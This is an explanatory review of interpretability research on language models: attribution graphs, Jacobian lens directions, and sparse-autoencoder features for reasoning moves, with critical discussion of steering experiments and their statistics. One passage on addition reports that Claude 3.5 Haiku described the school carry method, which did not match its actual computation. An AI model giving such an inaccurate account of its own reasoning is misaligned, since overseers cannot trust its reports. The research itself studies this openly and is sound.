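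Lindsey and colleagues tested this by clamping each group to a negative multiple of its usual activation. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the group that promotes naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the group that promotes naming a capital but left the "Texas" features largely unchanged. When they suppressed the naming group itself, the model's answers were no longer capitals.

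They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than suppression alone, because a damaged computation could produce any wrong answer, but only a model that looks up the capital of the state it has inferred should answer "Sacramento". Replacing Texas with places that are not American states sometimes required activating the new features more strongly.

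Besides the two-step route, the graph has direct connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, so the model seems to combine inference with a memorized association. The feature labels are simplified. For example, one of the "Texas" features responds to law and government in Texas, and the legal part of its meaning has no obvious role here.

### Rhyming words chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it write a second line to rhyme. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the new-line token, before the second line began, which suggests that the model found candidate rhymes in advance instead of waiting until the last word.

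When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. Replacing the planned word with "green" changed the ending only when they did it at the new-line token.

In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. One line published as a success ends in "hare", so the "rabbit" feature may sometimes represent the idea of the animal rather than the exact word. Without interventions, they found features for planned words in only about half the poems. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some words.

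The "green" feature is active on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings. It also influences the ending of a line that the model has not yet written. A reader who saw only the examples of the word would reasonably label the feature "the word 'green'" and miss this second role.

### Opposites in three languages

The clearest example of a feature for an operation comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who prompted a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They divided the computation into the operation (finding an opposite), the word it applies to, and the language of the answer, and replaced the features for each part separately.

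| Original features | Replacement | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | Synonym, from an English prompt | A synonym of "small", in the language of the prompt |
| The size meaning of "small" | The temperature meaning of "hot", from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot", in the language of the prompt |
| Language of the prompt | Another language | The opposite of "small", in the new language |

Replacing the antonym features made the model apply a different operation to the word "small", and replacing the features for "small" made it apply the same operation to a different word. This is good evidence that the two groups of features have separate roles. Features taken from an English prompt also worked in French and Chinese, so the operation does not depend on the language.

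To change the operation, the researchers again used unnaturally strong activations. They set the synonym features to six times their activation on the synonym prompt, and the change took effect at about four times. The graph also doesn't explain an important step. The antonym features seem to act partly by changing where the model attends, but the method copies the attention patterns without explaining them.

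Of the 27 features in the groups shared across languages, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs. A feature can therefore be active in every language without being equally influential in each. The shared features also often promote English words more directly than words in other languages.

### Tasks that the prompt shows by example

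A prompt can also specify a task through examples, such as "hot → cold, tall → short, big →". Todd and colleagues had earlier found directions, called function vectors, that represent such tasks. Adding one to the residual stream can make the model perform the task on a new word without any examples. Templeton and colleagues compare their addition feature to a function vector, and Lindsey and colleagues make the same comparison for the synonym and antonym features. However, their prompts named the task in words, so these results do not show how the model would recognize it from examples.

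When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it estimates the size of the answer and works out the last digit separately. One feature responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Combining that last digit with an estimate that the sum is near 92 gives 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of carrying the 1, which does not match the computation in the graph.

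The feature for 6 and 9 is also active on text that does not mention addition. In a table of astronomical observations, the earlier measurement periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and a new one began at minute 6. The feature was active just before the model had to predict the minute when the new period ended, 45. The model could infer how much to add only from the earlier rows.

The feature also responds to some academic citations. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which is the volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal began. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The new last digit matches that of 9 + 9, so the feature affects the prediction in this very different kind of text.

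These examples show the model reusing one operation in different contexts. They don't show how it detects that a context requires addition, which Lindsey and colleagues leave to later work.

### Intermediate concepts without a dictionary

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) looks for intermediate steps with a different tool, the Jacobian lens. The lens has one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary, so its directions are already labeled, unlike the features of a sparse autoencoder, which someone has to label.

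The researchers calculated how a small change to the activation vector in one layer affects the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones, and averaged over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(layer, t), for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying J by the matrix that turns final vectors into token scores gives a direction for each token. On average over many contexts, an activation vector that points strongly along the direction for "spider" tends to make the model more likely to write "spider" now or later, though it may not do so in a particular text.

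The lens directions active at one token account for at most 10% of the vector's variance, compared with at least 65% for the dictionaries of Claude 3 Sonnet. Only a small fraction of dictionary features align well with lens directions, and the others mostly represent syntax and other low-level information. But the basic lens has no direction for a concept whose name takes several tokens, as "Golden Gate Bridge" probably does.

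To test whether the model uses a concept, the researchers swapped the strengths of two lens directions and left the rest of the activation vector unchanged. For example, a vector with a strength of 3 along "spider" and 0.5 along "ant" would then have 0.5 along "spider" and 3 along "ant". On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping these two directions changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6, even though the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

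They repeated this on 50 two-step questions. The exchange produced the answer that matched the new intermediate concept in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They also tested a simpler explanation, that the direction for "spider" already contains some of the direction for "8". If so, exchanging the intermediate concepts should work at the same depth as exchanging the answers directly. But it took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent.

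Choosing directions by their effect on output and then finding that they affect output is somewhat circular, so the researchers built another representation of each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activation vectors on prompts that imply the concept. They split this representation into a part that a few lens directions could reconstruct and a remainder. On 90 two-step questions, swapping the lens part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, though that part accounted for only about 10–15% of the representation's variance. Swapping the remainder worked in 28% of trials, or 6% when the researchers kept it from reactivating the lens directions. The lens therefore seems to pick out the part of the representation that matters most for these questions.

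A model can also use the same representation of a concept for many purposes. The researchers replaced the representation of "France" with that of "China" on prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the answer for China each time. Across 16 such functions of countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The paper compares these representations to a "global workspace" because of this flexibility. The term comes from neuroscience and refers to information that is available to many mental processes at once.

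Another experiment shows more clearly than any of the dictionary studies that a representation can be present, correctly named and causally important for one task but have little or no effect on another task with the same text. The model read passages in Spanish, and the direction for "Spanish" was active whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage or notice a sentence in another language. Replacing this direction with the one for "French" changed the author the model named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish and still noticed an inserted French sentence.

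Nearly all this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. *J-Space*, a commentary published on Hugging Face, includes a small reproduction on an open model.

### From a step to a pattern of reasoning

Most of the features described here represent the results of reasoning steps, so such experiments don't show that a model has features for reasoning itself. "Texas" is what the model gets by inferring the state from the city, just as "spider" is what it gets by working out which animal spins webs. The inference happens in the connections between features, and a dictionary need not contain a feature for it. Replacing "Texas" with "California" changes the result, but the model still goes on to look up a capital.

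To show that a feature represents an operation, one has to replace it, keep the input the same, and check whether the model performs a different operation on that input. The antonym features pass this test in three languages, and the addition feature passes it in one program. The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 represents both an operation and part of what the operation applies to. The model needs many such features to add numbers in general, so no single one represents addition.

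Even an operation such as finding an opposite is much narrower than what people usually mean by a pattern of reasoning, such as answering a question in two steps, eliminating alternatives or working backwards from a goal, whatever the subject. Claude 3.5 Haiku combines two steps in the Dallas example and works backwards from the rhyme word "rabbit". But in the published graphs, the researchers recognize these patterns from how the features are connected. They do not identify a feature that is active whenever the model reasons in two steps and that changes the form of the reasoning when someone changes its activation.

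The model may still have general patterns of reasoning, which could exist in its weights without having features of their own. A dictionary could also split one general mechanism among several narrow features, which is why Lindsey and colleagues regard the amount of generalization they found as a lower bound.

The closest candidate for a feature of this kind comes from the lens. Sonnet 4.5 was given a history of choices ending in A, along with a statement that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad, and then had to choose between A and B. Directions for "repeat" were active in the happy case and directions for "switch" in the sad case. Swapping them reversed the choice. These directions represent a strategy and not just a fact about the world, but both strategies appeared by name in the prompt, and the test covered only one simple decision.

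In a broader experiment, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. Removing them over a wide range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but left tasks such as judging sentiment essentially unaffected. This shows that two-step answers depend on these directions, but it does not isolate a feature for two-step reasoning, because the removal also deletes the intermediate results. On school mathematics problems, the removal harmed performance much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. The researchers' explanation is that the written text can hold intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to keep in its activation vectors.

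## Features for doubt, exploration and checking in written reasoning

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, are a natural place to look for a feature that represents a general pattern of reasoning. Extra training has taught them to write a long chain of thought before they answer. This text often includes doubt about a result, a switch to another method or a return to an earlier step, and words like "wait" or "alternatively" tend to mark these moves. The same moves appear in geometry, chemistry and programming problems, so a feature for one of them would apply across subjects.

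Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, define five of these moves:

- Problem understanding: restating the problem or clarifying its constraints.
- Procedural planning: setting a sub-task or outlining the next steps.
- Backtracking: identifying a mistake and correcting it, or returning to an earlier step.
- Multi-perspective verification: checking a conclusion by another method or on particular cases.
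- Hypothesis reasoning: assuming something in order to see what follows.

All five definitions describe what the text does. A feature that is active during backtracking could represent the discovery of a mistake or the phrases that usually introduce a correction.

### Ten words and a score

The best-known search for such features starts from the phrases. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason by imitating chains of thought from the much larger R1. They trained a dictionary of 65,536 features on layer 19, about 60% of the way up the model. The dictionary's training text was half ordinary chatbot conversations and half R1's chains of thought.

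To find words that mark reasoning, the researchers compared R1's chains of thought with standard written solutions to the same problems. They took the words whose frequency rose most in the chains of thought, removed those that are common in books, and chose ten from the rest by hand: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another". "But" is too common to pass the filter, but they kept it because earlier researchers had treated it as a sign of reasoning. They counted "but" and "another" only when capitalized, because the lower-case forms mostly occur in other contexts.

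They then checked whether the model needs these words by preventing it from writing them. Accuracy on AIME 2024, 30 problems from an American mathematics competition for school students, fell from 53.3% to 20.0%. Banning the same number of randomly chosen words lowered it only to 48.6% on average. The model builds on what it has already written, so this is good evidence that writing these words helps it, but it is not yet evidence about features.

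The next step was to score every feature by how much of its activity occurs around the ten words. In a slightly shortened notation, the score is

ReasonScoreᵢ = Aᵢ · Hᵢ^α − Bᵢ

Aᵢ is feature i's share of all feature activity near the words. Galichin and colleagues computed it by dividing the feature's mean activation near the words by the sum of these means over the whole dictionary. "Near" means from two tokens before the word to three tokens after it. They used this window because a feature involved in a change of direction should be active as the model approaches the change and continues past it, not only on the word. Bᵢ is the same share calculated over all other tokens, so subtracting it penalizes features that are active everywhere.

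Hᵢ measures how evenly the feature's activity is spread over the ten words. If pᵢ(r) is the share that falls near the word r, then

Hᵢ = −Σᵣ pᵢ(r) log pᵢ(r) / log 10

This entropy is 1 if the feature is equally active near all ten words and 0 if it is active near only one. The exponent α, set to 0.7, controls how much evenness counts.

Suppose a feature accounts for 0.5% of all activity near the words and 0.1% elsewhere. If it is equally active near all ten words, its score is 0.005 − 0.001 = 0.004. If it is equally active near only two of them, H is 0.30, H^0.7 is 0.43, and the score falls to about 0.001. If it is active only near "wait", it scores −0.001 because H is then 0, even if it reliably detects moments of doubt.

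The score therefore favours features that respond to the whole group of words. Such a feature might represent a change of direction in the reasoning, or only the start of a sentence that opens with a connective, which needs no reasoning. Features for checks that the model makes without any of the ten words would score badly. The entropy term should penalise features that respond to a single word, but in later tests many features chosen by this kind of contrast did respond to single words.

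### From 200 candidates to 46 features

Galichin and colleagues calculated the scores on 10 million tokens of R1's reasoning, kept the top 0.3% of features, or 200, and read examples of each. A feature passed if the relevant concept was reliably present when the feature was active, if it was active in varied reasoning tasks, and if it raised the probability of words connected with reasoning. The researchers sorted the 46 that passed into uncertainty (hesitation and provisional claims), exploration (considering several possibilities) and reflection (re-evaluating earlier steps). They found the activity of the other 154 too ambiguous to classify, but do not claim that those features are irrelevant.

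The researchers also had GPT-4o describe each of the 46 features by its effect, using texts the model wrote while they steered the feature up or down. These labels often differ from the ones the researchers assigned by reading activating examples. The researchers labelled feature 61104 as uncertainty, while GPT-4o put it in a group for conceptual depth, whose features add analogies and discussions of trade-offs. They labelled feature 25953 as exploration, and GPT-4o labelled it as self-correction. Only two of the 46 ended up in GPT-4o's group for exploring several methods. A feature's effect need not match the text that activates it, but most readers will take a label like "uncertainty" to mean that the feature makes the model more uncertain, which needs a separate test.

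Features like these seem to occur in more than one layer and more than one model. In the extended version of *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on five other layers and looked for features with similar activations. In layer 15, they found a close match for 39.5% of the 200 candidates, compared with 24% of randomly chosen features. They also found features with similar activation patterns in a Nemotron model of the same size, although it is also derived from Llama 3.1.

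### What happens when the features are turned up

The steering experiments added each feature's direction using the formula given earlier, with a strength of twice the feature's maximum activation. In a first screening on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, nine of the 46 features raised accuracy by at least 0.5 percentage points. Another 29 changed it little or lowered it by no more than 2 points, and the remaining eight lowered it by up to 4. Galichin and colleagues then tested the nine best features, plus one (3942) that made the answers much shorter, and published results for seven of these ten. The model answered each problem four times, and its most common answer counted. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the average reasoning length in thousands of tokens in parentheses.

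| Feature | GPT-4o's group | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 53.3 (12.4) | 93.2 (3.9) | 50.0 (7.9) |
| 3942 | Edge cases and constraints | 56.7 (11.1) | 93.0 (3.4) | 46.5 (6.7) |
| 4395 | Depth and thoroughness | 56.7 (14.7) | 95.4 (4.1) | 52.0 (8.5) |
| 16441 | Conceptual depth | 60.0 (14.0) | 95.0 (4.1) | 54.0 (8.3) |
| 16778 | Numerical accuracy; self-correction | 56.7 (14.1) | 94.0 (4.7) | 51.0 (9.0) |
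| 25953 | Self-correction | 60.0 (12.8) | 94.2 (4.2) | 53.0 (8.1) |
| 46691 | Edge cases and constraints | 56.7 (14.0) | 94.2 (4.2) | 54.0 (8.0) |
| 61104 | Conceptual depth | 66.7 (12.0) | 95.0 (3.6) | 53.0 (7.5) |

The largest gain, from 53.3% to 66.7% on AIME, is four problems out of 30. Even if steering corrected four answers and spoiled none, a result at least this lopsided would occur by chance about one time in eight. Most of the other features gained one or two problems. On MATH-500 the best result is 11 more correct answers out of 500, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many answers steering corrected and how many it spoiled. Eleven corrections with no new errors would be convincing, but 20 corrections with nine new errors would give the same net gain, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

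The MATH-500 gains look better than they are because the researchers chose the nine features for doing well on these same 500 problems. An accuracy of about 93% on 500 problems has a standard error of roughly 1.1 points, so some of the 46 features would pass a threshold of 0.5 points even if steering did nothing. There is also some doubt about the baseline, because an appendix to the extended version by Galichin and colleagues gives the same unsteered figures but describes them as the accuracy of single answers, not of a vote among four. If the appendix is right and the steered results did use a vote, part of the gain comes from voting.

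The table also doesn't compare these features with unrelated ones pushed equally hard. Even an irrelevant disturbance can matter, since banning random words moved the MATH-500 score by 3.8 points, more than any feature in the table did.

The reasoning lengths are better evidence than the accuracies, because the average lengths cover many more tokens than the accuracies cover answers. Five of the seven features lengthened the reasoning on all three benchmarks, by as much as 20% for feature 16778 on MATH-500. When asked how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry", the unsteered model counts three in a few lines. The steered model checks the spelling repeatedly, switches between two and three, writes that it is getting confused, and finally answers three. So steering can produce the behaviour the labels describe, though in this case the extra checking did not improve the answer.

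Feature 61104, labelled uncertainty, had the best AIME score but shortened the reasoning on every benchmark, so the lengths do not fit a simple account in which more doubt leads to longer reasoning and then to better answers. The table shows that several of these features can change how much the model writes, but not that they cause good reasoning.

### Choosing features by what they make the model write

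Fang and colleagues argue that looking for strong activity near certain words is a poor way to find features that control reasoning. They instead select features by their effect on the output, in two stages. First, they multiply each feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into token scores, and keep the feature if at least two of the ten tokens it promotes most are keywords for the desired reasoning move. This removes over 99% of the dictionary. Second, they test each remaining feature by having the model continue 50 partly written solutions for 512 tokens, with and without steering. GPT-4o judges whether the steered text shows the move more clearly, and they choose the feature with the highest success rate.

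They tested the winners on DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B and Qwen3-8B, using new problems and a panel of three language models as judges. The table gives the average success rate over both models and all five moves.

| Method | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the scores of the keywords directly | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Inserting a written instruction into the reasoning | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Adding the average difference between texts with and without the move | 0.62 | 0.72 |
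| Steering with the selected feature | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The features came from mathematics problems, so the results on GPQA suggest that they are not tied to mathematics. Success varied by move, from 0.88 for restating the problem to 0.41 for hypothesis reasoning with DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B on AIME. Fang and colleagues also used ReasonScore to select the same number of candidates from their own dictionaries. About 30% of those could induce one of the moves, compared with 61% and 52% of the candidates from their first stage on the two models. By this test, many features that are active near reasoning words have little control over the reasoning.

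Fang and colleagues take steering's advantage over the keyword method as evidence that the features encode strategies and not just words. In one example, the model was testing values of m one at a time. Raising the score of the word "another" made it write "another value" and carry on as before. With steering, it instead proposed a different approach and compared the problem to a known formula for generating primes.

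The main experiments, however, used the last layer. After that layer, the model only rescales the vector and converts it into token scores. Adding a fixed direction there raises and lowers the scores of many words at once, so any change in strategy must come from the model processing the altered text it has already produced. The method's success may therefore show that adjusting the scores of many words works better than using a short list of keywords. In tests on Qwen3-8B, steering was about as effective in other layers after the twentieth, where the model still has some processing to do. But those tests also do not establish whether steering changes the model's strategy or only its vocabulary.

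Fang and colleagues collected wrong answers, inserted "wait" to make the model continue, and steered it towards a reasoning move chosen for the problem by a trained selector. This corrected between 6% and 33% of the answers, on average only about 7 percentage points more than inserting "wait" alone. The experiment included only wrong answers, so it cannot show how many right answers the same treatment would make wrong.

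Subtracting the features' directions had the opposite effect to some extent, making the moves 30% less frequent and the reasoning 14% shorter. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports a similar effect with a different kind of dictionary, which learns how fine-tuning changed the computation of a model's MLPs. Suppressing its features for hesitation shortened the responses and lowered accuracy only slightly. By contrast, accuracy fell steeply when Galichin and colleagues banned the ten words. Their list includes ordinary connectives such as "but" and "therefore", so the ban prevents much more than hesitation.

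How well dictionaries compare with simpler steering methods seems to depend on the task and on how researchers select the features. *AxBench* (2025), a general benchmark for steering language models, found that simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders.

### The full DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B is a smaller model trained to imitate R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained two dictionaries on R1 itself, one on general reasoning and one on mathematics. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* reports features for behaviours such as backtracking, but presents only a few selected examples and calls the work early.

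Steering R1 from the first token of its reasoning failed, and worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". Over 95% of R1's English chains of thought begin with "Okay,", and Goodfire suggests that the model treats this opening as part of the prompt. If so, researchers who steer too early could wrongly conclude that a feature has no effect.

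Goodfire also found that a feature labelled "Answer Quickly" shortened R1's reasoning about the meaning of life at strengths 5 to 7. At higher strengths the normal behaviour returned, and at still higher strengths the output became incoherent. A division feature behaved similarly when the model had to multiply 1,024 by 2. In Claude 3 Sonnet, steering a feature too strongly usually produced nonsense without first restoring normal behaviour. Goodfire tentatively hypothesizes that R1 detects the disturbance to its activations and corrects itself, as it does when a line of reasoning fails. Two examples are too few to establish this, and Goodfire says it has not studied the effect systematically. But the examples show that testing every feature at the same strength, as Galichin and colleagues did, may miss effects that occur only in a narrow range.

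### Moving features between prompts

A model can also write a chain of thought without any special training if the prompt contains worked examples. *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) tested whether such a prompt activates features that help with the answer. It used two older models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, and GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems. One prompt contained three problems with step-by-step solutions before the new problem, while the plain prompt contained only the new problem.

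The experiment took the activation vector at the last token of each prompt, in layer 2, and expressed it in sparse features. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025), in the preprint of *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, then replaced some of the feature activations in the plain run with those from the other run. They decoded the mixture into an activation vector and let the model continue. The measure was

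Δ log P = log P(correct answer, after the swap) − log P(correct answer, before)

In Pythia-2.8B, replacing just the two features that differed most between the runs raised the answer's log-probability by more than 2.5 (about 12 times as probable, if the logarithms are natural). Replacing more features gave no further improvement. In the 70M model, the same swap had no reliable benefit and often made the correct answer less likely. The preprint called this a "scale threshold", but two models are too few to establish one, and the published abstract describes only a contrast between them.

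The result for the larger model is evidence that something useful carries over from the prompt with worked examples, but it is weak evidence about reasoning features. Chen and colleagues found that randomly chosen features often worked better than the ones that differed most, and concluded that the useful information is spread over many features. The experiment therefore does not single out any feature that could be labeled a reasoning step. The automatic labels were also poor, with an average simulation score of 0.056 for the larger model, where 0 is chance.

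Another limitation is that the swap takes place at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning, so it cannot affect a particular moment of doubt or checking. The two prompts also differ in more than reasoning, since one shows the model what an answer should look like. A prompt with three solved problems but no intermediate steps would have helped separate these effects. Finally, an answer that becomes 12 times as probable can still be very unlikely, so a higher probability for the correct answer doesn't mean that the model gives it.

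### Does reasoning training create the features?

Comparing a reasoning model with its base model, the version before reasoning training, should reveal any features that training created. Galichin and colleagues made this comparison by training a dictionary in stages. They started with a dictionary trained on the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, using ordinary web text. They then continued training it after changing the text, the model, or both in turn. At each stage, they counted a reasoning feature as present if the dictionary contained a direction whose cosine similarity to that feature was at least 0.7.

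| Model | Text | Present, of the 200 candidates | Present, of the 46 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Web text | 6% | 0% |
| Reasoning | Web text | 9% | 0% |
| Base | Chains of thought | 17% | 4% |
| Reasoning (text changed first) | Chains of thought | 78% | 60% |
| Reasoning (model changed first) | Chains of thought | 73% | 51% |

They conclude that the features emerge only after reasoning training. The second row is a reason to read the others with caution, because the dictionary trained on web text contains none of the 46 features, even though the researchers had found all of them in the same reasoning model. Even with the right model and text, the method missed at least 40% of the features.

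The relevant comparison is between the base model and the reasoning model on chains of thought, where the figure rises from 4% to 51–60%, so training did change the directions in some way. It may have added new concepts, but it could also have rotated existing directions until their similarity fell below 0.7, as Galichin and colleagues acknowledge. It would also help to know how many features unrelated to reasoning disappear in the same comparison. If they disappear almost as often, the result reflects a general change in the model.

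Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, reach a different conclusion for some models. They propose that the base model can already use moves such as checking and backtracking, and that training mainly teaches it when to use them. To test this, they built hybrids in which the base model writes the text and the reasoning model only helps decide when to steer it.

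They first used a very small dictionary, trained on whole sentences, to sort each reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories. For each category, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards the reasoning model's next word at places where the two disagree. When the hybrid runs, the two models' predictions are compared at every token. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token. If they disagree, the dictionary identifies the category, and the hybrid adds the corresponding vector to the base model's activations. The measure of success is

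recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

where each term is an accuracy. For example, the base model Qwen2.5-32B solved 69.5% of the GSM8K problems. Its reasoning version, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, solved 97.2% and the hybrid 95.5%, a recovery of about 94%.

The results depended on how the reasoning model had learned. Four models had learned by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers that it finds itself. Their hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap on average over three sets of mathematics problems, although the vectors acted on only about 5–12% of tokens. Four others had learned by distillation, which trains a model to imitate the reasoning of a stronger one. Venhoff and colleagues put the recovery for these at 11%. (Their individual results average about 8%, or 11% if one includes QwQ-32B, which learned by imitation and then reinforcement.)

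The fairest comparison is between three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models that share the same base model. Recovery was 49–94% for the model trained only by reinforcement learning, 13–32% for the distilled model and 14–29% for QwQ-32B. So neither size nor base model explains the difference.

One of the distilled models is DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, which Galichin and colleagues studied. For this model, the hybrid recovered almost none of the reasoning model's advantage. On GSM8K it solved 44.0% of the problems, slightly fewer than the base model's 45.6%, while the reasoning model solved 94.3%. The two studies' results are therefore consistent for this model. The finding that its reasoning features are new may be correct without applying to models trained by reinforcement learning.

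The evidence that base models already "know how to reason" has limits too. When Venhoff and colleagues replaced the vectors with random directions, the hybrids did worse than the base model, and steering towards a random category cut the recovery from about 77% to 20–28%. The particular vectors and their timing clearly matter. However, they trained the vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's words. A vector that makes the base model check its work shows that the model can be steered to do so, but not that it uses that direction when it reads or writes a check on its own. A low recovery, as they note, could also mean that their training failed to find a suitable vector.

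Other results also fit the view that base models need little to reason well. Venhoff and colleagues cite work by Ward and colleagues in which a very small change to a model's weights recovered 73–90% of the reasoning performance. *Resa* describes a procedure that trains a sparse autoencoder to capture reasoning abilities in a source model, then uses it to guide the fine-tuning of another model on questions and answers without chains of thought. For certain base models, the fine-tuned model kept over 97% of the reasoning performance of a version trained by reinforcement learning, for about one dollar. This makes it less likely that reinforcement learning had built much from nothing, but it does not show which features, if any, the base model already had.

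The dispute is partly about what it means for a model to have a behaviour. Galichin and colleagues looked for nearly the same directions in a dictionary, while Venhoff and colleagues looked for any direction that could induce the behaviour. A base model could easily pass the second test and fail the first. Running the staged comparison on Qwen2.5-32B and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B would bring the two approaches closer together. If reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to doubt and check, many of the features for doing so should already be present in the base model's dictionary once that dictionary has been trained on chains of thought.

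## Whether these features track reasoning or its vocabulary

Most searches for reasoning features begin with text that looks like reasoning. A feature found this way could be active because the model is reconsidering a step, or only because the word "wait" has just appeared. The two usually occur together in a chain of thought, so separating them requires texts that contain only one of them. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" as an example of backtracking without the usual words, and "Please wait by the entrance" as a use of "wait" that involves no backtracking.

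Ma, Liang and colleagues, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, applied this idea to hundreds of features. None of the features they examined in detail passed. The significance of this result depends on how they chose the features and what they counted as reasoning.

### Three criteria and 1,400 candidates

Ma and colleagues set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature:

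- Reasoning specificity: it is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
- Non-spurious correlation: it stays inactive on text that only borrows the phrases of reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
- Semantic invariance: its activation stays about the same when the reasoning is rewritten in other words without changing the logic.

They used the first condition to pick candidates. Their reasoning texts came from s1K-1.1, which has chains of thought for 1,000 hard mathematics problems, and from General Inquiry, a set of about 6,000 questions on many subjects with written-out reasoning. Their other texts came from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and papers. They took 1,000 texts from each source, cut them to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation on each text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's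 d:

d = (mean on reasoning texts − mean on other texts) / pooled standard deviation

If a feature's peak activation averages 5 on reasoning texts and 3 on other texts, and the standard deviation is 2.5 in both groups, Cohen's d is 0.8. By convention, this is a large effect.

Ma and colleagues kept the top 100 features in each of 14 main configurations. Each configuration pairs one of the two reasoning sets with one of seven layers: three from Gemma 3 12B, three from Gemma 3 4B and one from DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B. Eight further runs, six on other models and two with other ranking measures, bring the total to 22 configurations.

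The candidates' average d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across configurations. These are medium to large effects, but the two groups of activations still overlap heavily. In one run, Ma and colleagues ranked features by how often they were more active on a random reasoning text than on a random Pile text. Even the top 100 features were more active on the reasoning text only about two times in three on average. Many candidates therefore met the first condition only loosely.

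### Inserting a few words

For each candidate, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which it was most active in the reasoning texts and inserted a few of them into Pile texts. The simplest version put three tokens at the start, which is less than 5% of the text. Other versions scattered the tokens through the text, replaced random words with them, or inserted pairs and triples of tokens that often occur together. The researchers compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones and classified each feature by the version with the largest effect. The table adds up their counts for the 14 main configurations, and some features appear in it more than once.

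| Effect of the inserted tokens | Cohen's d | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 614 (44%) |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 167 (12%) |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 255 (18%) |
| Negligible | below 0.2 | 364 (26%) |

Between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded at least weakly, depending on the main configuration, or 43–96% with the eight further runs included. Choosing the best of several versions exaggerates the effects slightly, but with 500 texts on each side, chance alone would rarely produce a d of 0.2.

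The large effects are good evidence that words alone can activate many of these features. The small effects are much weaker evidence. A d of 0.2 is only about a quarter of the typical difference between reasoning texts and Pile texts, so for such a feature the inserted words explain only part of that difference.

The averages can also give too strong an impression. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, on the mathematics texts, inserting tokens raised the candidates' mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for real reasoning. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for real reasoning. A few words thus reproduced the strong activations better than the typical ones. (Of the 14 main configurations, this was the one in which the fewest candidates responded.)

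The experiment compared the altered texts with unaltered ones but had no control in which three unrelated tokens were inserted. Any stray words at the start of a passage disrupt it, and some features may respond to the disruption. This probably doesn't explain most of the large effects, but it could account for some of the small ones.

Ma and colleagues also measured how much each feature depends on a small vocabulary. Their token concentration ratio is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its 30 most activating tokens. In Gemma 3 4B, the middle layers had lower ratios than the early and late ones, which is one reason the study focused on middle-to-late layers. Depending on the configuration, between 30% and 78% of the candidate features had a ratio above 0.5, meaning that 30 tokens accounted for more than half of the feature's activation.

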